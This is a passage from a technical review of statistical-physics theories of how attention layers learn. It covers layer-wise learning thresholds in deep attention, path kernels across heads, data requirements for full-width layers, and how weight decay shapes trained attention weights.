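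To find out whether attention can learn such weights, Barnfield and colleagues kept L and θ finite and let n grow in proportion to d. The student starts with all weights at zero and learns in three stages:

1. One gradient step moves the readout weights towards the average difference between the classes. The query vector q stays at zero, because the output does not depend on q while the readout weights are zero.
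2. A second step moves q, which acquires an overlap with ξ.
3. The student freezes q and fits the readout weights to new sequences.

The cosine of the angle between q and ξ approaches 1, with a gap proportional to d/n₀, where n₀ is the number of sequences in the first two stages. Barnfield and colleagues proved exact formulas for this cosine and for the final test error without using the replica method. With L = 10, R = 1, θ = 5 and balanced classes, simulations at d = 1,000 matched the formulas, and attention had a lower test error than both linear classifiers. The linear classifiers' test error cannot fall below about 21% in this setting, however much data they have.

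Attention can have a higher error than the linear classifiers, even with unlimited data for the readout. This can happen when too few sequences or badly chosen step sizes in the first two stages leave q poorly aligned with ξ, so that the layer emphasises the wrong tokens.

### When the advantage shrinks

These results all require the label to depend on only a few tokens. In the classification task with L = 10,000 and θ = 1, putting the signal in 1,000 tokens instead of one raises θR/√L to 10, and simple averaging then makes almost no errors. The information is also spread over many tokens in regression from worked examples in the input, which linear attention can solve, as a later section explains.

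Trained language models fit this pattern. Duranthon and colleagues cite experiments by Shen and colleagues (2024), who compared softmax transformers with alternatives that need less computation, in models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The alternatives were competitive on tests of general language ability but consistently worse at retrieving a fact from a long text.

Softmax's advantage also depends on signal strength. Marion and colleagues let the relevant token's shift grow with the dimension, as √(d/2). They replaced softmax with erf(λh), which acts on each score separately, and proved that the resulting layer predicts as well as the label noise allows if L ≪ 1/λ² ≪ d. But softmax has little left to gain at such a strong signal. If all tokens have equal variance, a linear layer that multiplies each token's projection on v⋆ by its score divided by √ν has an error of L/ν, or 2L/d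 here, which also vanishes when L ≪ d. Under this scaling, it is enough for the token weights to depend on the input, and the exponential becomes important only at moderate signal strengths.

The student's weights must also have the right size, because the length of k acts as an inverse temperature β. If βh is small, softmax is approximately linear:

softmax(βh)_a ≈ [ 1 + β(h_a − h̄) ] / L

where h̄ is the average score. A student with short weight vectors therefore behaves almost like linear attention. In single-location regression the best β is √ν, whatever the length of the sequence. But the weakest shift that softmax can detect grows as √(2 log L), so a student that faces such a weak signal needs a β of that order. If β stays at 1 and L is a million, the random energy estimate requires a shift of 14.3, compared with 5.3 at the best temperature. Hayase and colleagues expect their Gaussian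 equivalence to fail at the same order of β.

A softmax head that works at one sequence length can fail at another. *softmax is not enough (for sharp out-of-distribution)* (2024) proves that, for a fixed vocabulary and a nonzero temperature, no softmax head can keep its attention on a few tokens as the sequence length L grows. A finite vocabulary keeps a trained head's scores between fixed bounds, so each token's share of attention eventually shrinks like 1/L.

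## How are the layers of a deep attention network learned?

The theories in the previous sections describe a single trained attention layer. In a transformer, each layer attends to the output of the one before it, so the labels depend on the weights of all layers. Two theories handle such stacks, each with a different simplification. In the theory of Troiani and colleagues, the student learns the queries and keys and has no value matrices. In *Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory* (Tiberi, Mignacco and colleagues, 2024), the student learns the value matrices while the queries and keys stay fixed.

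### From layers to projections

Consider a network with K layers. Layer l uses one d × r matrix W_l for both queries and keys, and it turns its input X_{l−1} into

X_l = [ cI + softmax( X_{l−1} W_l W_lᵀ X_{l−1}ᵀ / d ) ] X_{l−1}

with X₀ = X. The number c is the strength of the skip connection, which adds a multiple of the layer's input to its output. The last layer has no skip connection and outputs only its L × L attention matrix, which is the label y.

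The matrix in brackets multiplies X_{l−1} from the left. It therefore mixes tokens with one another but never acts on the d entries within a token. After any number of layers, the result is still the original input times an L × L mixing matrix:

X_l = B_l X

To find B_l, let H_l = XW_l/√d be the projections of the original tokens onto the weights of layer l. The projections that layer l actually uses are X_{l−1}W_l/√d = B_{l−1}H_l. Hence

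B_l = [ cI + softmax( B_{l−1}H_l H_lᵀB_{l−1}ᵀ ) ] B_{l−1},  with B₀ = I

Each mixing matrix depends on the input only through H₁, …, H_l, so the network depends on the input only through LKr projections per sequence, however large d is. Placing W₁ to W_K side by side gives one teacher matrix W⋆ with Kr columns, and y is a function g of XW⋆/√d. This is a sequence multi-index model, so the replica formula, message passing and the weak recovery threshold from the replica section all apply. The order of the layers affects only how g treats the columns of W⋆.

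For two layers, the recursion is short enough to write out:

H₁ = XW₁/√d,  H₂ = XW₂/√d

B₁ = cI + softmax( H₁H₁ᵀ )

y = softmax( B₁H₂ H₂ᵀB₁ᵀ )

In the example from the first section, the tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 2) and the first-layer weights are (1, 1). With c = 1, the attention shares give B₁ the rows (1.38, 0.62) and (0.27, 1.73). If the second layer has weights (1, −1), its projections of the two tokens are 0.71 and −1.41, and mixing by B₁ changes them to 0.09 and −2.26. In the label, the first token's attention share on itself is then 0.55, compared with 0.82 if B₁ were the identity matrix.

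Troiani and colleagues store tokens as columns, and their printed formulas apply the transpose of the softmax matrix in the hidden layers. The mapping works with or without the transpose, although the numerical thresholds can depend on this choice. The argument does not extend to the nonlinear MLP blocks between a transformer's attention layers, because a nonlinear function of a token is no longer a weighted sum of the input tokens, so no L × L matrix can describe it.

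### Two layers, two thresholds

Troiani and colleagues solved the equations for two layers of width 1, sequences of two tokens and c = 1. They found three regimes as the sample complexity n/d increases:

| n/d | What message passing learns | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.14 | Neither layer | Same as without data |
| About 0.14 to 0.79 | Second layer only | Falls |
| Above about 0.79 | Both layers | Falls further |

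At d = 1,000, the second layer becomes learnable with 140 sequences, while the first layer requires 790. Simulations of AMP at this dimension, averaged over 16 runs, supported the theory. Weak and strong hints led to the same final overlaps, so there is probably no gap between AMP and the Bayes-optimal student here. The student's estimate of each layer has no overlap with the teacher's weights for the other layer. The three regimes persist over a wide range of c.

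The recursion suggests why the student learns the second layer first. The label depends on the two numbers in B₁H₂. A student that knows nothing about the first layer can still replace B₁ by a typical mixing matrix and get imprecise information about H₂ from the label. The first layer affects the label only by changing the proportions in which the entries of H₂ mix, and a student that does not know H₂ can hardly distinguish this change from a change in H₂.

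Troiani and colleagues tested this dependence at n/d = 1 by holding the second layer's overlap at a chosen value and running the equations for the first layer alone. The first layer's overlap stayed at zero unless the second layer's was almost 1.

The same mechanism occurs in networks without tokens. Troiani, Dandi and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental computational limits of weak learnability in high-dimensional multi-index models*, found that a student can learn some of a teacher's directions only after it has learned easier directions that the teacher couples to them.

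To find the second layer's threshold, one starts from zero overlap with both layers and calculates when a small overlap grows. For the first layer, Troiani and colleagues assume that the student already knows the second layer perfectly and calculate when a small overlap with the first grows. Knowing the second layer can only make the first easier to learn, so this assumption may make the first layer's threshold too low, but not too high.

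### The value 0.14 is too low

The lower threshold conflicts with the weak recovery formula that should produce it. At zero overlap, the two layers separate, so the formula from the replica section applies to the second layer's projections h₁ and h₂ of the two tokens. It gives 1/α as a sum over the products h_a h_b, where each term is the variance of the best estimate of the product from the label. This variance cannot exceed the variance of h_a h_b itself, and the variances of the products add up to L(L + 1), which is 6 for two tokens. The threshold therefore cannot be below n/d = 1/6, or about 0.167.

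With two layers, the correct value must be somewhat above 1/6. A student would achieve 1/6 if each label determined h₁ and h₂ up to a common sign, as it does for a single layer, but here the label depends on these projections only after an unknown first layer has mixed them.

However, the manuscript Troiani and colleagues released in February 2025 gives 0.14, and the cause of the discrepancy is unclear. The discrepancy affects the position of the first threshold more than the order in which the layers are learned. Their simulations also show this order.

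### Three layers and more

With three layers of width 1, AMP again learns the last layer first as n/d increases. The first and second layers then appear to have the same threshold, and their overlaps grow at about the same rate. Troiani and colleagues conjecture that in deeper networks too, the last layer is learned first and all the others are learned together afterward.

They support the conjecture with a limit of many layers and strong skip connections. Divide each layer's output by c, and let K and c grow together with c = βK. Each layer then changes the tokens only slightly, and adding up the changes gives

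B_{K−1} ≈ I + (1/βK) Σ_{l<K} softmax( H_l H_lᵀ )

The first K − 1 layers are interchangeable because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so they should become learnable at the same n/d.

The approximation keeps the terms with one attention matrix and drops all products of two or more, which is accurate only for large β. Each row of a softmax matrix sums to 1, so each row of the exact B_{K−1} sums to (1 + 1/c)^{K−1}, which tends to e^{1/β}, while each row of the approximation sums to 1 + 1/β. The sums are 1.105 and 1.100 at β = 10, but 2.72 and 2 at β = 1. The argument that the layers are interchangeable therefore requires skip connections much stronger than the combined effect of all the layers.

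### The order during training

Besides comparing students with different amounts of data, Troiani and colleagues followed individual students through training, using the same two-layer teacher. In a run at d = 1,000 and n/d = 1.2, AMP learned the second layer within a few iterations. It made no progress on the first layer until about the tenth iteration, when the second was almost perfect.

SGD learned the layers in the same order. Troiani and colleagues ran it eight times at d = 500 and n/d = 15, taking three consecutive steps on each batch of 200 sequences. It began to learn the second layer after one pass through the data, and the first only when it had nearly finished learning the second. SGD had 7,500 sequences for 1,000 unknown weights, while AMP had 1,200 for 2,000, so these runs do not show whether SGD keeps this order near the thresholds.

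In an experiment on real text, the order was reversed. Troiani and colleagues trained a small transformer with two attention layers and a linear readout to classify questions from the TREC data set. The data set contains about 5,500 questions in six classes, based on the type of answer expected, such as a person or a number. This task has no teacher, so they measured how similar each layer's weights were during training to their final values. The first layer approached its final weights before the second did. They note that Chen and colleagues (2023) had also observed faster convergence in the layers closer to the input.

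The TREC network lacks the theory's skip connections, and its query-key width is 64 for a token dimension of 128, whereas the theory assumes much narrower layers. It learns from class labels, while the student in the theory sees the last layer's entire attention matrix, which probably makes that layer much easier to learn. The words of a question also depend on one another, unlike the tokens in the theory. Troiani and colleagues leave open which of these differences reverses the order, so the order in the solvable model should not be read as a rule for transformers.

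### Paths through the heads

In Troiani and colleagues' model, the layers mix tokens without transforming them. Tiberi and colleagues study the transformation. Their network first maps each token from d to N dimensions with a trainable matrix V₀. Each of its K layers has m heads, and head h of layer l multiplies the tokens by a trainable N × N value matrix V_{l,h} and averages them with an attention matrix A_{l,h}. The layer adds the outputs of its heads. A linear readout turns one token, or the average of all tokens, into a single number.

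This network is simplified in that it has no MLP blocks and every layer computes its attention matrices from the original input X instead of the previous layer's output. The queries and keys can come from training all the weights, for example with gradient descent, but the theory then treats them as given.

With the attention matrices given, the network is linear in each value matrix, so one can expand it into a sum over paths. A path π chooses one head in each layer. Two layers of four heads have 4² = 16 paths, while twelve layers of twelve heads have 12¹², or about nine trillion. Along each path, the successive attention matrices combine the input tokens into one vector. If the readout uses token t, this vector is

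ξ_π = row t of A_{K,h_K} ⋯ A_{1,h_1} X

The network's output is a weighted sum over all paths:

f(X) = (1/√(m^K N d)) Σ_π v_π · V₀ ξ_π

Here v_π is the readout vector multiplied by the value matrices along the path. The network is therefore a deep linear network acting on a much longer input made up of all m^K vectors ξ_π. All of its nonlinearity is in the attention matrices.

### A kernel made of pairs of paths

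The student is Bayesian, with Gaussian prior weights and a tolerance 𝒯 for errors on the training labels. There is no teacher, and the labels can come from any source. The theory takes n and N to infinity at a fixed ratio n/N, while the numbers of heads and layers stay finite.

Tiberi and colleagues integrate over the weights one layer at a time, starting at the readout. Each step replaces a layer's weights with a small matrix of order parameters, whose size grows by a factor of m with each value layer. What remains at the end is an m^K × m^K matrix U, with one row and one column per path. The average prediction for a new sequence takes the form of kernel regression,

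f = κ_new · (κ_train + 𝒯I)⁻¹ · y

where κ_train contains the similarities between all pairs of training sequences, κ_new those between the new sequence and the training sequences, and y the labels. The similarity of two sequences is

κ(X, X′) = (1/m^K) Σ_{π,π′} U_{ππ′} ξ_π(X)·ξ_π′(X′) / d

Each term compares one sequence along path π with the other along path π′, and U sets its weight. In terms of the network's weights, U_{ππ′} is the posterior average of v_π·v_π′/N. The diagonal entries of U measure how strongly the network uses each path, and the other entries measure how far it coordinates two paths.

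The value of U minimises a sum of two terms:

(a term that depends only on U) + (n/N) × (1/n) [ log det(κ_train + 𝒯I) + yᵀ(κ_train + 𝒯I)⁻¹y ]

The first term pulls U towards the identity matrix. Up to constants, the expression in square brackets is minus twice the log-probability of the labels under a Gaussian distribution with covariance κ_train + 𝒯I. It is small when the directions in which the kernel varies most align with the labels.

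If N is much larger than n, the second term vanishes and U is the identity. The network is then a Gaussian process, the standard description of infinitely wide networks. It gives every path the same weight, useful or not, and never combines two different paths. When n/N is not small, the student can adapt the weights of the paths and how it combines them. This adaptation requires at least two paths, because with a single path U is a number that multiplies the kernel, and for 𝒯 = 0 this number cancels out of the prediction.

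Coordination between two paths can cancel any noise they share. If both paths have weight 1 and the entry that connects them is −1, the kernel depends only on the difference ξ₁ − ξ₂.

### Random heads and image labels

Tiberi and colleagues first tested the theory on a task where they could control the quality of each path. Each sequence has 30 noisy tokens, whose hidden state switches between two values. The probability of a switch at each step is 0.3 in one class and 0.7 in the other, and the network learns to identify the class from 100 training sequences. The network has two layers with two heads each. The researchers chose the first head in each layer so that the path through both heads classifies about 94% of the test sequences correctly on its own. The other heads have random queries and keys, and each of the three remaining paths alone does no better than chance.

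At N = 1,000, where n/N = 0.1, the network was less accurate than the good path alone, because U gave the two harmful paths almost the same weight as the good one. At N = 10, U nearly eliminated the harmful paths. It also gave the good path and the third random path a strong negative correlation, which improved accuracy further. Coordinating these two paths helped more when the tokens contained more noise that a network can learn to filter out.

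In the second task, each sequence contains three images, two of them labeled + and −, and the network must predict which of these labels fits the third. Tiberi and colleagues trained all the weights of a network with two layers of four heads by gradient descent on 528,000 sequences of handwritten characters from the Omniglot data set. They then held its queries and keys fixed and applied the theory to 600 sequences. With the best 𝒯 chosen for each N, accuracy was again higher at small N than in the infinitely wide limit, both on new characters and on pictures of clothing from a different data set.

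In both tasks, the predictions agreed well with samples from the posterior distribution, even at N = 10. This is surprising for the image task, where U has 136 independent entries, because the theory assumes this number is much smaller than N. The derivation uses saddle-point integrals and is not rigorous.

The matrix U computed from the weights of the network trained by gradient descent also had the same block pattern as the theoretical one, with most of the correlation occurring between paths that share a first-layer head. Tiberi and colleagues scored each head by adding the absolute values of the theoretical U over all pairs of paths through it. Without retraining, removing the two lowest-scoring heads, which held 25% of the parameters, reduced accuracy on Omniglot only slightly and improved accuracy on the clothing images.

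This is a practical but qualitative success, because the theory used 600 sequences and a Bayesian student, while the pruned network was trained on 528,000 sequences by gradient descent. The experiment does not compare the scores with simpler ways of choosing heads, such as the size of their weights.

### What each theory leaves out

The two theories complement each other closely:

| | Troiani and colleagues | Tiberi and colleagues |
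|---|---|---|
| Weights the student learns | Queries and keys, of finite width | Input projection, values and readout |
| Fixed parts | Values equal to the identity | Queries and keys |
| Input to each attention matrix | Previous layer's output | Original tokens |
| Data | Independent Gaussian tokens, labels from a teacher | Any sequences and labels |
| Fixed ratio | n/d | n/N |
| Main result | Data needed to learn each layer | Weight of each pair of paths |

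Tiberi and colleagues' theory takes the data as given, so it can make predictions for image tasks, but it needs a new numerical minimisation for each data set. It provides no general learning curve and no thresholds at which individual layers become learnable. Troiani and colleagues obtain such thresholds by assuming the simplest possible data. They also assume that the student is given the exact form of the teacher, including the number of layers and the strength of the skip connections.

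Neither theory captures how layers interact in a full transformer, where one layer's value matrices can add new features to the tokens and the next layer's queries and keys can use them. In Troiani and colleagues' network, later layers depend on earlier ones, but the earlier layers only mix existing tokens. In Tiberi and colleagues' network, the value matrices create new features, but no later attention matrix depends on them. Tiberi and colleagues list the learning of queries and keys, nonlinear MLP blocks and skip connections as open problems for their approach. The restriction to narrow layers is the easier one to lift in Troiani and colleagues' approach, and the attention-indexed model of Boncoraglio and colleagues does so for deep attention with full-width queries and keys.

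## How much data does a full-width attention layer need?

In a narrow attention layer, the student has to find only a few directions in a d-dimensional space. If the ratio ρ = r/d stays fixed as d grows, it has to estimate a whole matrix, which has 500,000 weights when d = 1,000 and r = 500. Each training sequence provides at most L² attention shares, and L stays finite as d grows, so the number of sequences n must be of order d², as in the first section's table.

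*Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (2023) considered fully connected teachers whose layers are about as wide as the input, and found that simple kernel methods are already optimal when n is of order d. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) describes optimal learning in this regime as linear regression. Neural networks outperform these methods only when n is of order d². With few sequences, a student can learn even less from an attention layer, because flipping the sign of every token leaves the attention scores unchanged, so they have no linear part.

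### Bilinear sequence regression

Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear Sequence Regression*, studied the estimation of a large matrix from sequences in a model without attention. The label is a single number:

y = (1/√(dLr)) Σ_a Σ_i X_ai (UV)_ia

U is a d × r matrix that acts on the entries within a token, and V is an r × L matrix that acts on the positions. Both have independent Gaussian entries. This model is a simple transformer whose attention and MLP blocks contribute nothing, leaving only the embedding, the skip connections and the readout. Unlike in the attention models so far, L grows in proportion to d. The unknown matrix S = UV/√r has dL entries, and the sample complexity is n/(dL).

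A student that flattens the sequence can fit all dL entries by linear regression. If the labels have no noise, its error is 1 − n/(dL), where 1 is the error without data, so it needs n = dL sequences to reach zero. A student that knows S is a product of two narrow matrices needs fewer. U and V together have r(d + L) entries, but r² of these are redundant, since replacing U by UM and V by M⁻¹V leaves the product unchanged for any invertible r × r matrix M. When r is smaller than both d and L, this leaves

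n = r(d + L − r)

Erba and colleagues obtained the same exact recovery threshold from the replica method. For d = L = 100, it compares with flattening as follows:

| Width r | Sequences for zero error | Error of linear regression at that n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 975 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 3,600 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 7,500 | 0.25 |
| 100 or more | 10,000 | 0 |

For n < dL, the optimal student has a lower error than linear regression even when r is larger than d and L. The advantage shrinks as r grows, because the entries of UV become independent Gaussians with no structure to exploit. The gain therefore comes from using the factorisation of the teacher's weights into a part for tokens and a part for positions, and presenting the data as a sequence would not help without it.

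A popular convex method, which looks for the matrix with the smallest sum of singular values that fits the labels, needs three times as many sequences as the optimal student when d = L and r is small. Message passing matched the optimal error in simulations with dimensions around 100. Erba and colleagues searched numerically for a gap between message passing and the optimal student and found no sign of one, but they did not prove that there is none. With label noise, the error stays positive at any finite n/(dL), so there is no exact recovery threshold.

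### Scores in place of projections

Boncoraglio and colleagues bring attention back and return to sequences of finite length. In their attention-indexed model, the label depends on the tokens only through the scores of K symmetric d × d matrices S₁ to S_K:

h_ab⁽ˡ⁾ = ( x_a·S_l·x_b − δ_ab Tr S_l ) / √d,  y = g( h⁽¹⁾, …, h⁽ᴷ⁾ )

where δ_ab is 1 if a = b and 0 otherwise. For tied attention, S_l = W_lW_lᵀ/√(rd), and the entries of each W_l are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The scores are jointly Gaussian in the limit, because no single direction dominates a matrix of such high rank.

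Without the subtracted trace, a token's score with itself would average √(ρd), or about 22 at d = 1,000 and ρ = 0.5, while the scores fluctuate by only 1 or 2. Each token would then attend almost entirely to itself.

Deep attention fits the definition through the same recursion as in the narrow case, with the score matrix h⁽ˡ⁾ replacing the product of projections H_l H_lᵀ. A two-layer network therefore depends on a two-token sequence through only six scores, whatever its width, while the narrow theory would need 2,000 projections at r = 500. Additional heads add more score matrices.

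### Cleaning a noisy matrix

For a single layer, the replica calculation leaves two unknown numbers. One is the student's squared error,

m = ‖Ŝ − S⋆‖² / d

where Ŝ is the student's estimate of the teacher's matrix S⋆ and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. With this scaling, m = 1 without data. The other number is a noise level Δ. In the large-d limit, learning from n labelled sequences is equivalent to receiving one noisy copy of the matrix,

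Y = S⋆ + √Δ Z

where Z is a symmetric matrix of Gaussian noise whose off-diagonal entries have variance 1/d. Message passing produces such a copy in every round, when it adds the corrections from all sequences to its current estimate.

The next step is to clean Y. Rotating a Gaussian W gives an equally likely W, so the student has no reason to prefer any directions other than the eigenvectors of Y. The optimal estimate keeps those eigenvectors and corrects only the eigenvalues:

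λ_i → λ_i − (2Δ/d) Σ_{j≠i} 1/(λ_i − λ_j)

Noise pushes eigenvalues apart, and the correction moves each one back towards its neighbours. For example, at d = 1,000 and r = 500, S⋆ has 500 eigenvalues equal to zero, and the others lie between about 0.12 and 4.12. Noise with Δ = 0.0001 spreads the zero eigenvalues between −0.014 and 0.014, and the correction returns them almost exactly to zero.

This also shows how much error remains after cleaning. Written in the eigenvectors of S⋆, the matrix has an empty block of size (1 − ρ)d × (1 − ρ)d. A student that knows the rank can remove the noise from that block but not from the rest, which makes up a share 1 − (1 − ρ)² of the matrix. For small Δ and ρ below 1, the error is therefore

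m ≈ (2ρ − ρ²) Δ

The labels determine Δ through a second equation. With α = n/d² and I independent equations per sequence, it is

Δ = m / (2αI)

S⋆ has about d²/2 distinct entries, so 2αI is the number of equations per entry. The factor m appears because the student's remaining error in the other entries acts as noise in each equation.

In *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024) solved these equations for a network with quadratic hidden units. This network is equivalent to the attention-indexed model with a single token, so each label gives one equation. Their message-passing algorithm reaches the optimal error at every α and ρ. But at width 1, message passing has the gap described in the replica section, and they report that it needs n/d of about 1.13 for exact recovery.

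### Counting equations for softmax labels

Together, the two equations give the exact recovery threshold. Each round of message passing multiplies a small error by (2ρ − ρ²)/(2αI), so the error dies out if

α > (ρ − ρ²/2) / I

Counting the unknowns in WWᵀ gives the same threshold. W has dr entries, but rotating its r columns among themselves does not change WWᵀ. These rotations have about r²/2 parameters, which leaves d²(ρ − ρ²/2) unknowns. When r ≥ d, the rank does not restrict WWᵀ, and the number of unknowns is d²/2, as for any symmetric matrix.

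On the other side of the count are the equations per sequence. The L × L score matrix is symmetric and has L(L + 1)/2 distinct entries, but softmax hides part of it. Adding a constant to all the scores in one row leaves the attention shares in that row unchanged, so the labels reveal only differences within rows:

log( y_ab / y_ac ) = β (h_ab − h_ac)

Here β is the inverse temperature. One might expect to lose one equation for each of the L rows. But if row a shifts by s_a and row b by s_b, the matrix remains symmetric only if s_a = s_b. Only a common shift of the whole matrix remains hidden, so

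I = L(L + 1)/2 − 1

For two tokens, the student learns h₁₁ − h₁₂ and h₂₂ − h₁₂ but not the third number needed to determine all three scores. With ρ = 0.5, there are 0.375 d² unknowns and two equations per sequence, so exact recovery requires n = 0.1875 d² sequences.

| Tokens L | Distinct scores | Usable equations | Recovery threshold n/d² at ρ = 0.5 | Sequences at d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
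| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.1875 | 187,500 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 0.075 | 75,000 |
| 10 | 55 | 54 | 0.0069 | 6,944 |

If the student saw the scores before softmax, the threshold for two tokens would be 0.125. Softmax therefore raises the data requirement by a factor of 1.5 at L = 2, and by less than 2% at L = 10. Boncoraglio and colleagues state the factor as 1 + 2/(L(L + 1)), which would be 1.33 for two tokens, but their equations give 1.5.

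As the replica section showed, the softmax does not increase the amount of data needed by a layer of width 1 when L ≥ 2. The score matrix of such a layer has rank one, and a matrix with a common shift added generally would not, so the student can recover the shift. A wide layer can produce any symmetric score matrix, so the student cannot tell what the shift is.

The student knows β and can divide the logarithms by it, so every finite β gives the same equations and the same error in S. This requires noise-free labels of unlimited precision. At large β most attention shares are extremely small, and rounding would erase the information they carry. The error in the predicted shares does depend on β, since the same mistake in a score changes a sharp softmax more than a flat one.

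If the label is the layer's output, the L × d matrix of mixed tokens, the student can solve for the attention matrix, because it knows the input tokens and there are fewer of them than dimensions. A single number per sequence would give the student much less information. With such labels, counting free parameters suggests that it needs at least 375,000 sequences at d = 1,000 and ρ = 0.5, whatever the length L.

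Simulations of message passing agreed with the predicted error for two and three tokens at d = 100, and for four and five tokens at d = 120. Boncoraglio and colleagues expect the formulas to hold for long sequences too, as long as L is much smaller than d.

If r is large but much smaller than d, the natural measure of data is n/(dr), and weak recovery starts at n/(dr) = 1/(2I). For two tokens, the student learns nothing below n/(dr) = 0.25. Above that, its error falls as x(2 − x), where x = 4n/(dr), and reaches zero at n/(dr) = 0.5. If r is instead proportional to d, the student starts to learn at any positive n/d².

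### Labels from hardmax

As β goes to infinity, softmax becomes hardmax, which gives all the attention in each row to the token with the highest score. Boncoraglio and colleagues solved this case for two tokens, where the labels contain only the signs of h₁₁ − h₁₂ and h₂₂ − h₁₂, at most two bits per sequence. A finite number of bits per unknown cannot determine real numbers exactly, so the error stays positive at any finite α and there is no threshold for exact recovery.

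For small widths, Boncoraglio and colleagues put the weak recovery threshold at n/(dr) ≈ 0.563, but this value appears to be too high. The student's correction after seeing a label is proportional to the derivative of the probability that two correlated Gaussian variables have the observed signs. The published formula uses the joint density of the two variables instead of this derivative. Evaluating that formula at zero overlap reproduces 0.563, while the correct derivative gives 0.403.

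A direct calculation confirms the lower value. The threshold is again 1/(2I), where I is now the amount of the scores' variance that the labels explain. Softmax labels determine two independent combinations of the scores exactly, so I = 2. Hardmax labels give only the signs of two score differences. The sign of a Gaussian variable retains a fraction 2/π of its variance, so two independent signs would give I = 1.27. The two differences share the score h₁₂ and have a correlation of 1/3, which lowers I to 1.24 and gives a threshold of about 0.403. Hardmax labels therefore require about 1.6 times as many sequences as softmax labels before learning starts.

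The same slip affects how fast the error falls. Boncoraglio and colleagues found that the squared error in S decays roughly as 1/α. Late in learning, a new label is informative only if one of the differences is smaller than the student's typical error √m, which happens in a fraction of order √m of the sequences. The published formula counts only sequences in which both differences are that small, which is much rarer. With the correct fraction, I is proportional to √m, and the two equations for m and Δ give √m ∝ 1/α. The squared error in S then decays as 1/α², and the probability of predicting a wrong label decays as 1/α, as it does for the Bayes-optimal perceptron of the first section. This match is plausible because each hardmax label is the sign of a linear function of S.

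Their simulations of message passing at d = 100 agreed with the published curve. But the algorithm's corrections use the same function as the curve, so the agreement does not prove that the curve is correct.

### Several layers and other gaps

The formulas for both models come from the replica method with the replica-symmetric assumption and have not been fully proved. Boncoraglio and colleagues expect that an existing proof for one matrix and one token could be extended to several of each. The counting argument independently supports the softmax threshold, but it does not give the error below the threshold or show that a fast algorithm reaches zero error above it.

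With several layers, the reduction to a cleaning problem still holds, but the problem is harder. The student receives K noisy matrices,

Y_l = S_l + Σ_m (√Δ)_lm Z_m

where Δ is now a K × K matrix of noise levels. If Δ is diagonal, each layer has its own noise and the student can clean the matrices one at a time. Otherwise the noise in different layers is correlated, and the best estimate of one matrix depends on the eigenvectors of the others. No general solution to this problem is known. Boncoraglio and colleagues suggest approximating the optimal cleaning step with low-degree polynomials of the noisy matrices, which would give a practical algorithm but not an exact error. Their numbers therefore apply only to single layers, even though deep attention fits their model. Xu and colleagues noted in September 2026 that tractable calculations of this kind remain limited to one layer with one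 head and tied weights.

Separate query and key matrices are probably the easiest extension, since Erba and colleagues already denoise rectangular matrices without symmetry. Counting unknowns and equations gives a guess for the threshold. A matrix of rank r without symmetry has r(2d − r) unknowns, twice as many as in the tied case. Adding a separate constant to each row now leaves the softmax output unchanged, so each sample gives L² − L equations. For two tokens and ρ = 0.5, the estimate is n = 0.375 d², double the tied value.

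All these thresholds also assume that the student knows the teacher's width and weight distribution. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (2025) instead studies students that minimise a training loss. The next section discusses the weights of these students.

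## What weights does a trained attention layer end up with?

*Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, by Boncoraglio and five colleagues, describes the weight matrix that minimises the training loss when the labels come from an attention-indexed teacher and n is of order d². The student is one tied softmax head of width r, and its loss is

Σ_μ ‖ y_μ − softmax(scores of X_μ under W) ‖² + λ|W|²

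The last term is weight decay, the usual penalty on weight size. The teacher's matrix S⋆ can have a different width, r⋆, and Gaussian noise perturbs the teacher's scores before the softmax.

### Weight decay on a product

The student's scores depend on W only through S = WWᵀ/√(rd). The sum of the squared entries of W equals the trace of WWᵀ, so

|W|² = √(rd) × (sum of the eigenvalues of S)

S has no negative eigenvalues, so this sum is its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. A squared penalty on W is therefore a linear penalty on the eigenvalues of S.

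A linear penalty favours low rank because its gradient is the same for small eigenvalues as for large ones. Suppose the loss for an eigenvalue x ≥ 0 is (x − s)²/2 before any penalty, so the minimum is at s. Adding the penalty λx moves the minimum to s − λ, or to zero if s is below λ. Adding a squared penalty λx²/2 instead moves it to s/(1 + λ), which is positive whenever s is. For example, if λ = 0.4 and five eigenvalues have s equal to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the linear penalty gives 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the squared penalty gives 0.14, 0.29, 0.43, 0.57 and 0.71.

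The same bias exists when queries and keys have separate weights. If two numbers u and v have the product s, then (u² + v²)/2 is at least |s|, with equality when u and v have the same magnitude. The matrix version of this inequality turns weight decay on two factors into a nuclear norm penalty on their product. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, proved that the local minima under weight decay correspond to those under the nuclear norm penalty for any differentiable loss. They also proved that the difference between the two penalties shrinks exponentially during gradient descent with very small steps, as long as the weights stay bounded, so the pressure towards low rank starts long before training converges.

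### The learned matrix in one formula

The student's matrix at the lowest training loss has the same eigenvalue distribution as

S = η ( S⋆ + δZ − εI )₊

where Z is the Gaussian noise matrix from the previous section. The formula amounts to four steps:

1. Add noise of strength δ to the teacher's matrix.
2. Lower every eigenvalue by ε.
3. Set the negative eigenvalues to zero.
4. Multiply the rest by η.

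The noise comes from the limited number of sequences and from label errors, while the shift ε comes from weight decay. The Bayes-optimal student also works from a noisy copy of S⋆, but it corrects each eigenvalue according to the positions of all the others, whereas the trained student lowers them all by the same amount.

The formula comes from a replica-type calculation with six unknowns. Two of them, Tr(SS⋆)/d and Tr(S²)/d, determine the test error, because the student's and teacher's scores on new sequences are jointly Gaussian. The width r does not affect the error as long as it is at least the rank of the matrix in the formula, so a student with r = 3d does no worse than one with r = d.

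The researchers present these results as claims with a proof sketch. The sketch replaces the products of tokens with independent Gaussian matrices, then follows approximate message passing to the solution with the lowest training loss. Most steps extend existing proofs from one token to several. The last step requires a stability condition that excludes replica symmetry breaking. The researchers checked this condition numerically in every case they plotted, but their solver is least accurate at small λ near the point where the student stops fitting all the labels.

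### From collapse to two bulks

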